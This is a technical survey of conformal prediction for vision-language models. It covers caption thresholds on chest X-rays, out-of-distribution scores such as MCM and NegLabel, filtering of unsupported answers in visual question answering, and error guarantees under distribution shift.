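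For pleural effusion the models were about equal, with TPRs of 50.0% and 48.6% at FPRs of 11.0% and 9.2%. For cardiomegaly the full-report model was, if anything, slightly better. It admitted 60.7% of matching queries at an FPR of 22.5%, compared with 54.1% at 20.8% for the impressions-only model. For both conditions, the impressions-only model had a higher TPR at most error levels mainly because its threshold was less strict for label captions. This fits the researchers' explanation that impressions resemble the queries, but it means the shorter training texts improved the calibration without improving the classifier.

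### What a correct threshold would have achieved

A hospital could avoid the mismatch by calibrating on label captions. For edema, it would compute the distances between the edema query and images that doctors have confirmed show edema. The usual guarantee would then apply to new edema images of the same kind.

At a TPR of 90%, though, the FPR would be high. For edema, the impressions-only model had an FPR of 39.7% at a TPR of 79.6%, and 71.5% at a TPR of 97.0%, so its FPR at 90% would be between the two. For pleural effusion, the full-report model's FPR at a TPR of 90% would be between 31% and 68%. For cardiomegaly, the FPR was already 48.0% at a TPR of 79.6%. Calibration cannot fix this, because the distances of true and false label captions overlap too much.

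Negation may be part of the reason. *Xplainer* (2023) explains that radiology reports often mention both the presence and the absence of an observation in very similar words, and that the two are hard for a model to tell apart when it compares a text with an image. From the example report above, a model learns to match an X-ray of clear lungs with a text containing the words "effusion", "consolidation" and "edema". A caption that asserts one of these conditions may then have a fairly small distance to a healthy image. *Xplainer* therefore compares a positive caption with a negative one ("There is no …") for the same image, instead of applying a threshold to the positive caption alone.

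### A score for the wording of the caption

Kumar and colleagues' second nonconformity score measures how unfamiliar the wording is and ignores the image. It takes three steps to compute:

1. Embed the query caption with the text encoder.
2. Compute its cosine distance to the embedding of every training text.
3. Average the 500 smallest of these distances.

The researchers computed the same score for each caption in the calibration set and ranked the query caption among them. They expressed this rank as the highest error level, α, at which the rule would still admit the caption, which is essentially the conformal p-value described earlier. A caption that passes only at a very small α is unlike the texts the model learned from. Since the score does not depend on the image, a user could check a caption once, before any X-rays arrive.

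A user could also apply both rules to each query. If each rule has an error level of α, together they may reject up to 2α of matching queries, so each would have to run at α/2 to keep the total at or below α. Kumar and colleagues tested the two scores separately.

Kumar and colleagues judged the second score by comparing it with the model's AUROC for each condition. Edema, whose captions were closest to the training captions, had the best AUROC, and consolidation, whose caption was farthest from them, had the worst. They conclude that distance from the training captions can be used to identify which zero-shot tasks are reliable.

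Four conditions are very weak evidence that the score is related to AUROC. If the two were unrelated, the chance that the closest condition would have the best AUROC and the farthest one the worst would be 1/4 × 1/3, or 1 in 12. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance once in 24 tries. Both models showed the same general pattern, but they used the same images, labels and captions, so the second result adds little evidence.

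The four conditions also differ in ways unrelated to wording. Some are probably harder to see on an X-ray than others. If few reports mention a condition, its caption has few close neighbours among the training texts, so its score can be large even if it closely imitates a radiologist's writing. The consolidation caption was also unusual because Kumar and colleagues wrote it themselves instead of taking it from earlier work, it was the only one for its condition, and it specified the right lung. Any of these could have lowered the AUROC.

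A better test would keep the condition fixed and vary the wording. It could embed a dozen descriptions of an enlarged heart, including "the heart looks too big", and check whether descriptions farther from the training texts separate the images less well. All the captions in the study used medical language, so it never tested the layperson's query that motivated the second score.

The researchers had some data for testing whether the second score can detect a bad caption, but they left them out. They started with 17 captions, measured the AUROC of each on the training images, and discarded three with poor results, one each for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and consolidation. Good captions would presumably have scored lower on the second score than these three, and checking this would have been a direct test.

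Discarding them also affects the main results. The selection used only training images, so it did not leak information from the calibration or test sets. But it required labelled images, which a zero-shot user often lacks. The tables also cover captions that had already done well on the training images, so the first caption a user thinks of may well do worse.

The 100 repetitions redrew only the calibration distances and kept the same two trained models and test images. For both scores, the reported margins therefore leave out the variation that would come from retraining the models or using another hospital's X-rays.

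### Later tests on medical images

Kumar and colleagues posted the only version of their paper in October 2022, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment as of late 2026. Later work on medical vision-language models has mostly used prediction sets, with scores based on softmax probabilities over a list of labels.

The most closely related study is *Estimating Uncertainty in Multimodal Foundation Models using Public Internet Data* by Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2023), who call the 2022 study the closest work to their own. They tested BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, on photographs of 114 skin conditions and on microscope images in 25 classes. They calibrated it either on images from the same dataset or on images found by searching the web for each label.

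With calibration images from the same dataset, coverage was within 1.5 percentage points of the target at every error level. When the researchers applied the ordinary conformal rule to the web images, coverage was always too low, by 2.6 to 6.8 points. At α = 0.10, the prediction sets included the true skin condition in 87.4% of cases instead of 90%. The shortfalls on the chest X-rays were much larger, at 47 to 80 points for the same α. Dutta and colleagues used the same label wording for calibration and testing, so only the images and the errors in their labels differed. The two studies used different models, scores and data, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that the change of text caused most of the shortfall in the X-ray study.

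Dutta and colleagues' own method also calibrates on web images, but it allows for search results that don't match their labels. It uses each image and the surrounding text to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. It then repeatedly discards images and assigns labels at random according to those estimates. Coverage met or exceeded the target in nine of ten tests and fell 0.8 percentage points short in the other. On the microscope images at α = 0.10, coverage exceeded the target by 8.2 points, and the average prediction set contained 18 of the 25 labels, compared with 16 after calibration on the same dataset.

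The prediction sets had correct coverage but were too large to be very useful. At the 90% level, with calibration on the right data, the average set for a skin photograph contained 77 of the 114 conditions. As with edema, the calibration worked but the scores could not separate the labels.

Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, come closer to the original setting, because one of their three models was trained on MIMIC-CXR. They tested that model on three other sets of chest X-rays, and the other two models on images of tissue samples and retinas. They calibrated on up to 16 labelled images per class, which they compared with the same label prompts as in testing. Average coverage over all nine datasets was close to the target, but coverage on individual datasets often missed it.

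Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues offer several reasons for those misses. The test images come from patients who are not in the calibration set, and that set is small enough for chance to affect the results. The calibration set also had the same number of images for every class, while the test data did not. If the model does badly on a common disease and well on a rare one, a balanced calibration set gives the common disease too little weight and makes the threshold too strict.

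They also tested using the same few images first to improve the model and then to calibrate it. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but coverage fell below the target because the improved model fits those images better than new ones. Their solution resembles the 1998 method that conformal prediction grew out of. For each test image and each possible label, it adds the image with that label to the calibration images and refits a small classifier on top of the frozen encoders. This treats the test image like all the others, which restores the coverage guarantee if the images are exchangeable. The prediction sets were also up to 27% smaller than with ordinary split conformal prediction.

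*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* compared expert readers' judgements with a CheXbert-based score that earlier conformal systems had used to decide which model-written reports were clinically acceptable. It found no positive agreement between the two. Even when the calibration texts match the queries, a threshold calibrated with this score could meet its stated error rate and still release reports that a radiologist would reject.

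## Do other scores separate bad queries better than cosine distance?

Several scores separate bad queries better than cosine distance, at least when the system has a list of known labels. Split conformal prediction can set a threshold for any score that accepts the same share of good queries (the TPR), so the better score is the one that accepts fewer bad queries (a lower FPR). In a 2024 comparison on ImageNet, with thresholds that kept 95% of the known images, plain cosine admitted 61% of the unknown ones, while a score that also used words that should not match the known images admitted 28%. The gains are smaller when bad queries resemble good ones. Similarity scores also have trouble recognising questions that an image can't answer, because the image can be on the right topic without containing the answer.

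### From the best cosine to maximum concept matching

Suppose a classifier has K known labels with captions y₁ to y_K. The plainest score for an image x is its distance to the closest caption:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ cos(x, yₖ)

This score has a weakness because some images have fairly high cosines with almost every text. In an invented example, a dim photograph of a sparrow has a best cosine of 0.24 and an average of 0.12 over the whole list. A photograph of woven fabric, which is not on the list, has a best cosine of 0.26 and an average of 0.19. Any threshold that admits the sparrow also admits the fabric, because the fabric's best cosine is higher.

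Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which compares the best cosine with the others:

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(cos(x, yₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(x, yⱼ)/τ)

MCM is the largest softmax probability, computed with the temperature τ set to 1 instead of CLIP's 1/100. Because cosines are small compared with 1, the score is close to (1 + best cosine − average cosine)/K. MCM therefore ranks images roughly by the gap between their best and average cosines. This gap is 0.12 for the sparrow and 0.07 for the fabric, so MCM correctly scores the sparrow higher.

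MCM still depends only on the differences between cosines, so at any temperature it gives the same score to the tree and the real sparrow from the earlier example. It works only if unknown images tend to have nearly equal cosines with all the known labels, which Ming and colleagues observed in their data.

The conformal rule can use 1 − MCM as its nonconformity score. The calibration set can be images from the listed classes without class labels, because neither this score nor the best cosine uses the true label. With a large calibration set and α = 0.05, the rule's FPR is close to the published FPR95.

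The table compares the two scores for different sets of known classes. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over four collections of unknown images (iNaturalist for plants, SUN and Places for scenes, and Textures).

| Known classes | Best cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Pet breeds | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Dishes | 2.37 | 1.86 |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 13.93 | 2.60 |
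| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 69.08 | 42.74 |

For cars and pets, plain cosine distance works as well as MCM or better. A photograph of a forest is already far from the name of every car, which leaves little room for improvement. MCM does better with the ImageNet lists, and on the full list it cuts the FPR by 26 percentage points.

Ming and colleagues also prove that softmax cannot raise the FPR if the labels other than the best match have nearly equal cosines for unknown images and the temperature is above a certain limit. For a 100-class example, they estimated this limit at 0.65, below their temperature of 1. But the estimate depends heavily on the detection threshold. They used about 0.011, and lowering it to 0.0105 raises the limit to 1.25, so the theorem would no longer cover their setting. The measured FPRs are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

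A system could also ignore the captions and measure how far an image's embedding lies from the average embeddings of the known classes. On ImageNet, Ming and colleagues got an AUROC of 73.1% from one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 90.8% for MCM. The Mahalanobis distance did better in a test where the unknown images shared their backgrounds with photographs of birds but showed other objects, with an FPR95 of 2.2% compared with 5.9% for MCM.

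### Words that should not fit

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added thousands of negative labels to the list. These are words unrelated to any known class. An image of a known class should fit them poorly, while an unknown image may fit some of them well. With negative labels z₁ to z_M, their score is

S(x) = Σₖ exp(cos(x, yₖ)/τ) / [Σₖ exp(cos(x, yₖ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(x, zⱼ)/τ)]

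The NegLabel score S(x) is the share of the softmax probability that goes to the known labels, and the nonconformity score is 1 − S(x). Because S(x) sums the probabilities of the known labels instead of taking the largest, it is still high when an image's probability is split between "husky" and "malamute". The temperature is 1/100, as in CLIP.

Negative labels can fix the problem with the tree. If "tree" is a negative label with a cosine of 0.28 to the photograph, the three bird names, at 0.15 and below, get almost none of the probability. For the photograph of the real sparrow, the bird names keep nearly all of it, as long as no negative label has a cosine close to 0.30.

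The method chooses the words in three steps:

1. Collect the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database.
2. Measure each word's distance to every known label in the text embedding space, and take the 5th percentile of those distances. This is close to the smallest distance, but a few odd labels cannot distort it.
3. Keep the 10,000 words with the largest values.

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the same version of CLIP and the same four collections of unknown images as Ming and colleagues.

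| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine | 61.25% | 86.87% |
| MCM | 43.93% | 90.82% |
| Softmax with negative labels | 28.19% | 93.76% |
| The same, averaged over 100 groups of negative labels | 25.40% | 94.21% |

The method in the last row splits the negative labels into groups of 100, computes the score within each group and averages the results. A negative word that happens to fit a known image then distorts only one group's score.

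The average combines very different rates for different kinds of unknown image. The final version admitted 1.9% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist but 43.6% of the images in Textures. Lee and colleagues noticed a possible reason when they plotted CLIP's image embeddings in two dimensions, where the Textures images lay close to the ImageNet ones.

The choice of words also matters. Ten thousand random WordNet words gave an FPR95 of 34.7%, so much of the gain comes from having negative labels at all. Titles of English Wikipedia articles gave 47.8%, which is worse than MCM with no negative labels. With only 100 words, the selection procedure did much worse than random selection (99.2% compared with 45.0%), because the words farthest from the known labels are also far from the unknown images. Performance was best at 10,000 words and got worse beyond that, as the procedure started to include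 words closer to the known classes.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many words with a simple model. It assumes that a known image matches each negative word with probability p₁ and an unknown image with a larger probability p₂, independently for each word. A detector counts the matches and rejects images with too many. With invented values of 2% for p₁ and 3% for p₂, 1,000 words would give an FPR95 of about 31%, and 2,000 words about 10%. The real improvement was much smaller, from 36.1% to 30.4%. Because words overlap in meaning, their matches are not independent, and doubling the number of words adds much less than twice the information.

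### Changing the wording of the prompt

Part of NegLabel's advantage comes from its caption template. Jiang and colleagues tried eight templates with the same method:

| Template | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| A dark photo of a {label}. | 54.00% |
| A cropped photo of a {label}. | 47.41% |
| A blurry photo of a {label}. | 46.64% |
| A low resolution photo of a {label}. | 42.73% |
| A photo of a {label}. | 36.78% |
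| A good photo of a {label}. | 32.65% |
| {label}. | 28.34% |
| The nice {label}. | 25.40% |

Results differ more between the best and worst templates than between NegLabel and MCM. With the ordinary template "A photo of a {label}.", NegLabel's lead over the published MCM result shrinks from 18.5 points to about 7. Template wording may also explain why Jiang and colleagues measured 61% using the highest cosine alone, while Ming and colleagues, who used "this is a photo of a", measured 69%.

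The ranking of templates comes from the same four image collections as the main result, so "The nice {label}." may have a smaller advantage on other unknown images. Someone choosing a template for their own system would need examples of unknown images to compare FPRs. They can't use the calibration set to choose, because every template reaches the same TPR once it has its own threshold.

Averaging the text embeddings of several templates reduces dependence on any one template. With a larger version of CLIP, Ming and colleagues lowered MCM's FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2% by averaging five templates, which worked slightly better than averaging 80 templates. Averaging adds no work for each image because the system can compute the text embeddings in advance.

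Lee and colleagues found the sensitivity to phrasing in a similar kind of detector, which compares the known labels with prompts such as "an unrelated object". The detector also performed worse when the prompt text was corrupted. In a conformal system, recalibrating after the template changes brings the TPR back to its target, but the FPR may remain higher than before.

### When bad queries resemble good ones

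Unknown images that are close in meaning to the known classes are harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues treated 100 ImageNet classes as known and ten others as unknown. The FPR95 was 60.0% for MCM and 40.2% for NegLabel, so even NegLabel would still admit about two in five of the unknown images.

There is a limit that no score can beat. For any set of possible queries, take the probability that a matching query falls in the set, minus the probability that a non-matching one does. Let d be the largest value of this difference over all sets. The queries that a rule admits form one such set, so for every score and every threshold

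TPR − FPR ≤ d

If d is 0.30, a rule with a TPR of 95% must have an FPR of at least 65%. A better score can bring the FPR closer to this limit but cannot lower the limit, which depends on the queries. A calibration set of matching pairs contains no information about d, so a user who assumes nothing about the bad queries has to allow for d = 0, where bad queries are distributed exactly like good ones and pass just as often. To guarantee an FPR below the TPR, the user has to assume something about the bad queries or collect examples of them.

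NegLabel and MCM are also designed for a list of labels, which a free caption doesn't have. A user could supply a fixed set of rival texts and score the caption by its softmax probability against them. The guarantee would hold if the same rivals were used in calibration and in use. But unrelated words would make poor rivals. "A man on a motorcycle" fits a photograph of a man on a bicycle better than thousands of random nouns do, so it would pass easily. To catch the error, the list would need a similar caption, such as "a man on a bicycle".

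### Questions about the wrong image

Many newer vision-language models write answers to questions instead of scoring captions. They often answer even when the image is blank or doesn't match the question, which researchers call a mirage. A filter could compare the image with the question before the model answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with split conformal thresholds.

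They collected questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, tissue images, scanned documents and video frames. Each question appears with four images in turn:

- the image it is about;
- a black image;
- a wrong image from the same domain;
- a wrong image from another domain.

The first pairing is valid and the system should answer. The other three are invalid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated the answers, and a second language model judged from each response whether it was a mirage.

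The researchers set each threshold at α = 0.10 on 250 valid image-question pairs and tested it on 500 other questions, which gave 500 valid and 1,500 invalid inputs. Besides the cosine between image and question, they tried scores from the answering model. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers. The hidden-state probes are linear classifiers that predict whether an input is invalid from the model's internal activations before it answers.

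| Score | AUROC | Mirages among invalid inputs | Valid inputs left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 74.1% | 8.8% |
| CLIP cosine | 85.3% | 47.5% | 12.6% |
| SigLIP cosine | 92.1% | 22.5% | 12.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 60.4% | 59.1% | 16.6% |
| Hidden-state probe, one layer | 86.5% | 36.9% | 13.4% |
| Hidden-state probe, several layers | 85.3% | 22.9% | 28.2% |

SigLIP's cosine was the best of these scores. It left less than half as many mirages as CLIP's cosine while losing about as many valid answers, so the choice of encoder can matter as much as the scoring formula.

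The last column includes valid questions that the model declined without any filter, so it is not the filter's own error rate. CLIP's filter itself rejected between 3.8% and 12.6% of valid inputs, and SigLIP's rejected between 4.0% and 12.8%. Both ranges are consistent with the 10% target, as the theory predicts when calibration and test questions come from the same collection.

The probe on several layers rejected at least 19% of valid inputs, which is too many to be explained by chance. This is possibly because the researchers fitted the probe to the same data they used to set its threshold, which tends to make a threshold too strict.

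The mirage rate also understates the FPR. An invalid input counts as a mirage only if it passes the filter and the model then gives an unsupported answer, so the FPR was at least 47.5% for CLIP and at least 22.5% for SigLIP. The judge tended to flag too many mirages, though. In an audit of 420 responses, human annotators agreed with only about half of those it flagged. The judge gives a response the same verdict whichever filter let the input through, so the comparison between filters is more reliable than the percentages.

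### Why the right topic is not enough

On a separate test of 1,000 questions, SigLIP's cosine score distinguished valid images from black ones with an AUROC of 99.2%, and from images of another domain with an AUROC of 96.3%. For wrong images from the same domain, the AUROC was only 81.8%.

One question, "What is the last month plotted along the x axis?", was paired with the wrong image, a page from a financial statement. Both suggest a business document, so their cosine may well be high, but the page has no chart. Without a filter, the model answered "March 31, 2013". A question about a chest X-ray poses the same problem when it is paired with another patient's X-ray. A score that measured only the topic could not tell valid images from wrong ones in the same domain, so its AUROC would be 50%. SigLIP's 81.8% shows that it picks up some detail beyond the topic, but not enough to separate the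 two reliably.

Questions also differ from the captions that CLIP and SigLIP learned from, which describe what is in the picture. A question leaves out the thing it asks about, so "What type of drink is this?" fits a picture of beer as well as one of milk. Calibrating the conformal threshold on questions adjusts for this difference, but it cannot supply the missing information.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained a score. They adjusted the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that passes image information to the language model, so that each question matched its own image better than wrong ones, then set a threshold meant to keep 95% of valid inputs. On the 1,000 test questions, it accepted 92.6% of valid images and no black images. It also accepted 18.6% of wrong images from other domains and 54.4% of those from the same domain, which were the most plausible. This happened even though the score was fairly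 accurate on average as a probability that the image was valid, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

Some of these images may be ambiguous. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

### Training the model to decline

A filter can only discard answers, so Ahmed and colleagues also changed the model that generates them. After that first training stage, they trained the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired with one valid image and three invalid ones. They trained it to give the correct answer for the valid image and a sentence declining to answer for the others.

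The researchers applied this recipe to ten models, some with several random seeds, for 15 training runs in all. A second judge, which was also given a caption of the image the model had received, was more lenient because it did not count a description of the wrong image as a mirage. By its count, the models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of invalid inputs before training and 3% to 18% after. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same domain. In a control experiment, the researchers used only valid images and trained the model to decline unanswerable questions about them. The model still produced mirages on 77% of invalid inputs, so the training had to include invalid images.

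To compare training with filtering, they added the SigLIP filter to each original model and set its threshold so that it left as many valid questions unanswered as the trained model did. Of 13 comparable runs, the trained model had clearly fewer mirages in nine, the filter had clearly fewer in one, and three were ties. The comparison favoured the filter, because the filter's threshold was set using the test data. The two approaches gave similar results on four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but on InternVL3.5-8B, mirages remained on 32.5% of invalid inputs with the filter and 16.5% with training.

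Chest X-rays were an exception. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the SigLIP filter had a mirage rate 9 to 13 percentage points lower than the trained model's. Similar-looking X-rays are hard for both methods, so the method that is better overall may not be better on a hospital's own images.

Training does not let the user choose an error rate. Across four random seeds of the same recipe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B left between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions unanswered. Ahmed and colleagues could adjust this rate after training by adding a constant to the model's internal score for starting its answer with a refusal. For one seed, the adjustment lowered the rate from 29.2% to 10.0% on the development data, and the adjusted model produced mirages on 10.3% of invalid inputs. The internal score is a single number for each query, so an engineer could use it as a nonconformity score and set the cutoff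 with split conformal prediction on fresh valid questions.

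## Why does the guarantee fail when inputs shift, and what can be proved then?

The rank proof assumes that a matching query's distance is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration distances. If a new camera or caption style makes true captions fit their images less closely, their distances tend to be among the largest, and the rule rejects more than a fraction α of them. The excess depends on how far the distribution of distances has shifted. Several corrections have proven guarantees, but each needs extra information, such as labelled data from the new source or a limit on the size of the shift.

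### How far the rejection rate can rise

Let F(t) be the share of matching queries from the calibration source with a distance of at most t, and H(t) the same share for matching queries from the new source. At a threshold q, the rule rejects this share of the new queries:

1 − H(q) = [1 − F(q)] + [F(q) − H(q)]

The first bracket is the rejection rate without a shift, which averages at most α over calibration sets. The second is the gap between the two curves at the threshold. It cannot exceed D, the largest value of F(t) − H(t) over all t. On average, therefore,

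rejection rate after the shift ≤ α + D

In the earlier example, matching distances were normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold at α = 0.05 was 0.682. The table shows the rejection rate on matching queries when only their mean distance changes.

| Change in mean distance | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 10% |
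| Half a standard deviation up | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| One standard deviation up | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| Two standard deviations up | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| One standard deviation down | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

For a rise of one standard deviation, the largest gap between the curves is 38 percentage points, so the bound at α = 0.05 is 43%, while the actual rate is 26%. The bound is loose because the curves are furthest apart at 0.625, halfway between the two means, and the threshold is well above that.

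Anyone with enough confirmed matching pairs from the new source to estimate D could instead measure the error rate directly, by counting how many of those pairs the rule rejects. The bound is more useful for working out which shifts matter. If a new scanner changes every pixel of every image but the distances keep the same distribution, D is zero and the error rate does not change.

A simpler bound covers changes in the mix of queries. If no kind of matching query becomes more than c times as common as it was in the calibration source, the rule rejects at most cα of the new matching queries, because those it rejects also become at most c times as common. A hospital that expects no group of patients to more than double its share could run the rule at α/2 to keep the rejection rate for matching queries at or below α.

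### When distances get smaller

If matching distances fall by one standard deviation, the rule rejects only 0.4% of matching queries at α = 0.05, so the guarantee holds easily. But the same change may well lower the distances for non-matching queries too. For example, if new preprocessing software reduces all distances by 0.05, the mean distance for false captions drops from 0.70 to 0.65, and the rule admits 74% of them instead of 36%.

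Users would probably not notice, because they would see fewer true captions rejected than before. Recalibrating on the new matching pairs would lower the threshold to 0.632 and return the rates to 95% and 36%.

### The total variation bound

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved a more general bound in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. D compares only events of the form "the distance is at most t", so it is never larger than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of distances, and it can be much smaller. If the mean stays at 0.60 but the standard deviation doubles to 0.10, the total variation distance is 32 points and D is 16. The bound from D is then 21%, and the actual rejection rate is 20.5%.

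The bound of Barber and colleagues lets every calibration pair come from a different distribution. For independent data it becomes

rejection rate ≤ α + 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th calibration distance and the query's distance. When all the calibration pairs come from a single source, the factor of 2 makes this weaker than α + D. It is more useful when the calibration pairs were collected over months, during which the source itself changed.

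To handle gradual change, Barber and colleagues give older pairs less weight. Each calibration pair gets a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the query gets a weight of 1 and an infinite distance. The threshold is the smallest distance such that the pairs at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. If the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past, and the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation per step, the rejection rate exceeds α by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). After one sudden change k pairs ago, the excess is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 new pairs and 5 after 300.

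Lower weights leave less data to set the threshold. At ρ = 0.99, the past pairs have a total weight of at most 99, so the query has at least 1% of the total weight, and the threshold is infinite for any α below 0.01. When Barber and colleagues used this ρ for prediction intervals on 3,444 records of electricity transfers in Australia, coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%. If the data are exchangeable, the original guarantee still holds with fixed weights.

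### Reweighting for a known shift

If the user knows how the images have changed, they can weight the calibration pairs to resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the answer for a given input does not. For image-text pairs, the mix of images may change, but the true captions for any given image must be worded as before, so the proof does not cover a change from full radiology reports to short prompts.

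The weight w(x) of an image x is the density of such images in the new source divided by their density in the calibration source. For a query with image x, calibration pair i has the normalised weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

and the query has the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is again the smallest distance at which the calibration pairs at or below it have a total weight of 1 − α. The proof follows the same reasoning as the rank proof. Given the n + 1 pairs in unknown order, the chance that the query is pair i was 1/(n + 1), and under covariate shift it is pᵢ.

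Suppose 90% of a hospital's calibration images come from an old X-ray machine and 10% from a new one, and the hospital then starts using both equally. Matching distances have a mean of 0.60 for the old machine and 0.65 for the new one. The unweighted threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.692, and it now rejects about 12% of matching queries. Dividing each machine's share of current use by its share of the calibration images gives weights of about 0.56 (0.5/0.9) for old-machine images and 5 (0.5/0.1) for new-machine images. These weights raise the threshold to 0.717, which brings the rejection rate back to 5%.

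Weighting the calibration pairs reduces precision. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives about 360 for the 1,000 calibration pairs here. The higher threshold also admits more false captions. If their mean distance is 0.70 for both machines, the FPR rises from 43% to 63%.

When the groups are known, as they are here, calibrating a separate threshold for each machine is simpler. A guarantee within each group holds however the mix of groups changes, with no need to estimate the new mix, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out for class labels.

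In most cases the weights are unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), which requires no labels. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. An artificial shift lowered coverage to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. An image embedding has hundreds of dimensions, which makes the weights much harder to estimate. The proof doesn't cover estimated weights, and bad estimates can break the guarantee even when no shift has occurred.

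### Inputs that the calibration set could not contain

Weighting fails when the new source produces images that the calibration source never does. If the calibration source contains only photographs and the query is a pencil sketch, the calibration density in the weight's denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The query then has all the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the rule admits the sketch with any caption.

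The same thing happens well before the weight becomes infinite. With 1,000 calibration pairs of average weight 1 and α = 0.05, the threshold is infinite for any image with a weight above about 53. The guarantee for matching queries still holds, but only because the rule does not check these images, which are the ones least represented in the calibration data.

Tibshirani and colleagues assume finite weights, but they got infinite ones in practice. One of their classifiers assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new in about 2% of cases, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps the estimated weight at 99. With 1,000 calibration pairs of average weight 1, a weight of 99 is still enough to make the threshold infinite. A larger calibration set could make the threshold finite, but for a sketch it would still be calculated entirely from photographs.

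Better estimates of the weights would not help, because the calibration data contain no information about sketches. True captions of sketches might have distances near 0.65 or near 0.95. The calibration photographs would look the same in either case, so a method that uses only them must choose its threshold in the same way. To be safe if the distances are near 0.95, it has to admit nearly everything. Barber and colleagues likewise conclude that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that bears no resemblance to the old one.

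### Adjusting α from feedback

A system that learns afterwards which queries matched can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level with one that changes after every outcome. Applied to matching queries, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the rule rejected the t-th matching query and 0 if it admitted it, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a wrongful rejection lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which loosens the threshold, and a correct admission raises it by 0.00025. At the target rate of one rejection for every 19 admissions, the changes cancel out.

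Gibbs and Candès proved that after T outcomes the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from. Once αₜ falls below 0, the rule admits everything, so αₜ can only rise. Above 1 the rule rejects everything, and αₜ can only fall. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The total change in αₜ is γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ, so that sum is bounded too, and its average shrinks as T grows.

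Convergence can be slow. With these settings and α₁ = 0.05, the bound is 191/T, so it takes about 19,100 matching queries to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. A step size of 0.05 cuts this to 2,000, but then a single rejection lowers αₜ from 0.05 almost to zero. Even the smaller step can be too large. After a shift of one standard deviation in the normal example, the correct level for the old calibration set is 0.0041, which is less than a single downward step, so αₜ would repeatedly drop below zero and the next few queries would all be admitted.

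*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a later version that runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. All versions need the true outcome, so for an admission rule, someone has to find out whether each query matched, including those the rule admitted. A guarantee on the long-run average also does little to limit errors in any particular period, since a rule that admitted everything for 95 days and rejected everything for five would meet it.

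### Preparing for the worst case

A user who has no feedback or data from the new source can still decide how large a shift to withstand. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) consider all score distributions within a divergence ρ of the calibration distribution and set the threshold high enough for the worst of them. They prove that this threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, taken at a stricter level that depends only on α, ρ and the type of divergence.

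One common choice is the chi-squared divergence, half the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the new density to the old one. If the ordinary rule runs at level a, the highest rejection rate that any distribution in this range can produce is

a + √(2ρ·a(1 − a))

The user sets this equal to α and solves for a. (Cauchois and colleagues print the corresponding formula for a divergence without the half, but it is correct for the version with it.)

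A shift of one standard deviation in the normal example has a divergence of 0.86. To maintain α = 0.05 under every shift of that size, the rule must use a level of about 0.0014, which requires more than 700 calibration pairs instead of 19. This raises the threshold from 0.682 to 0.750. After the shift in the example, the rule would reject only 2.3% of matching queries, because the threshold is set for the worst shift of that size. But it would admit 84% of false captions if their mean score stayed at 0.70.

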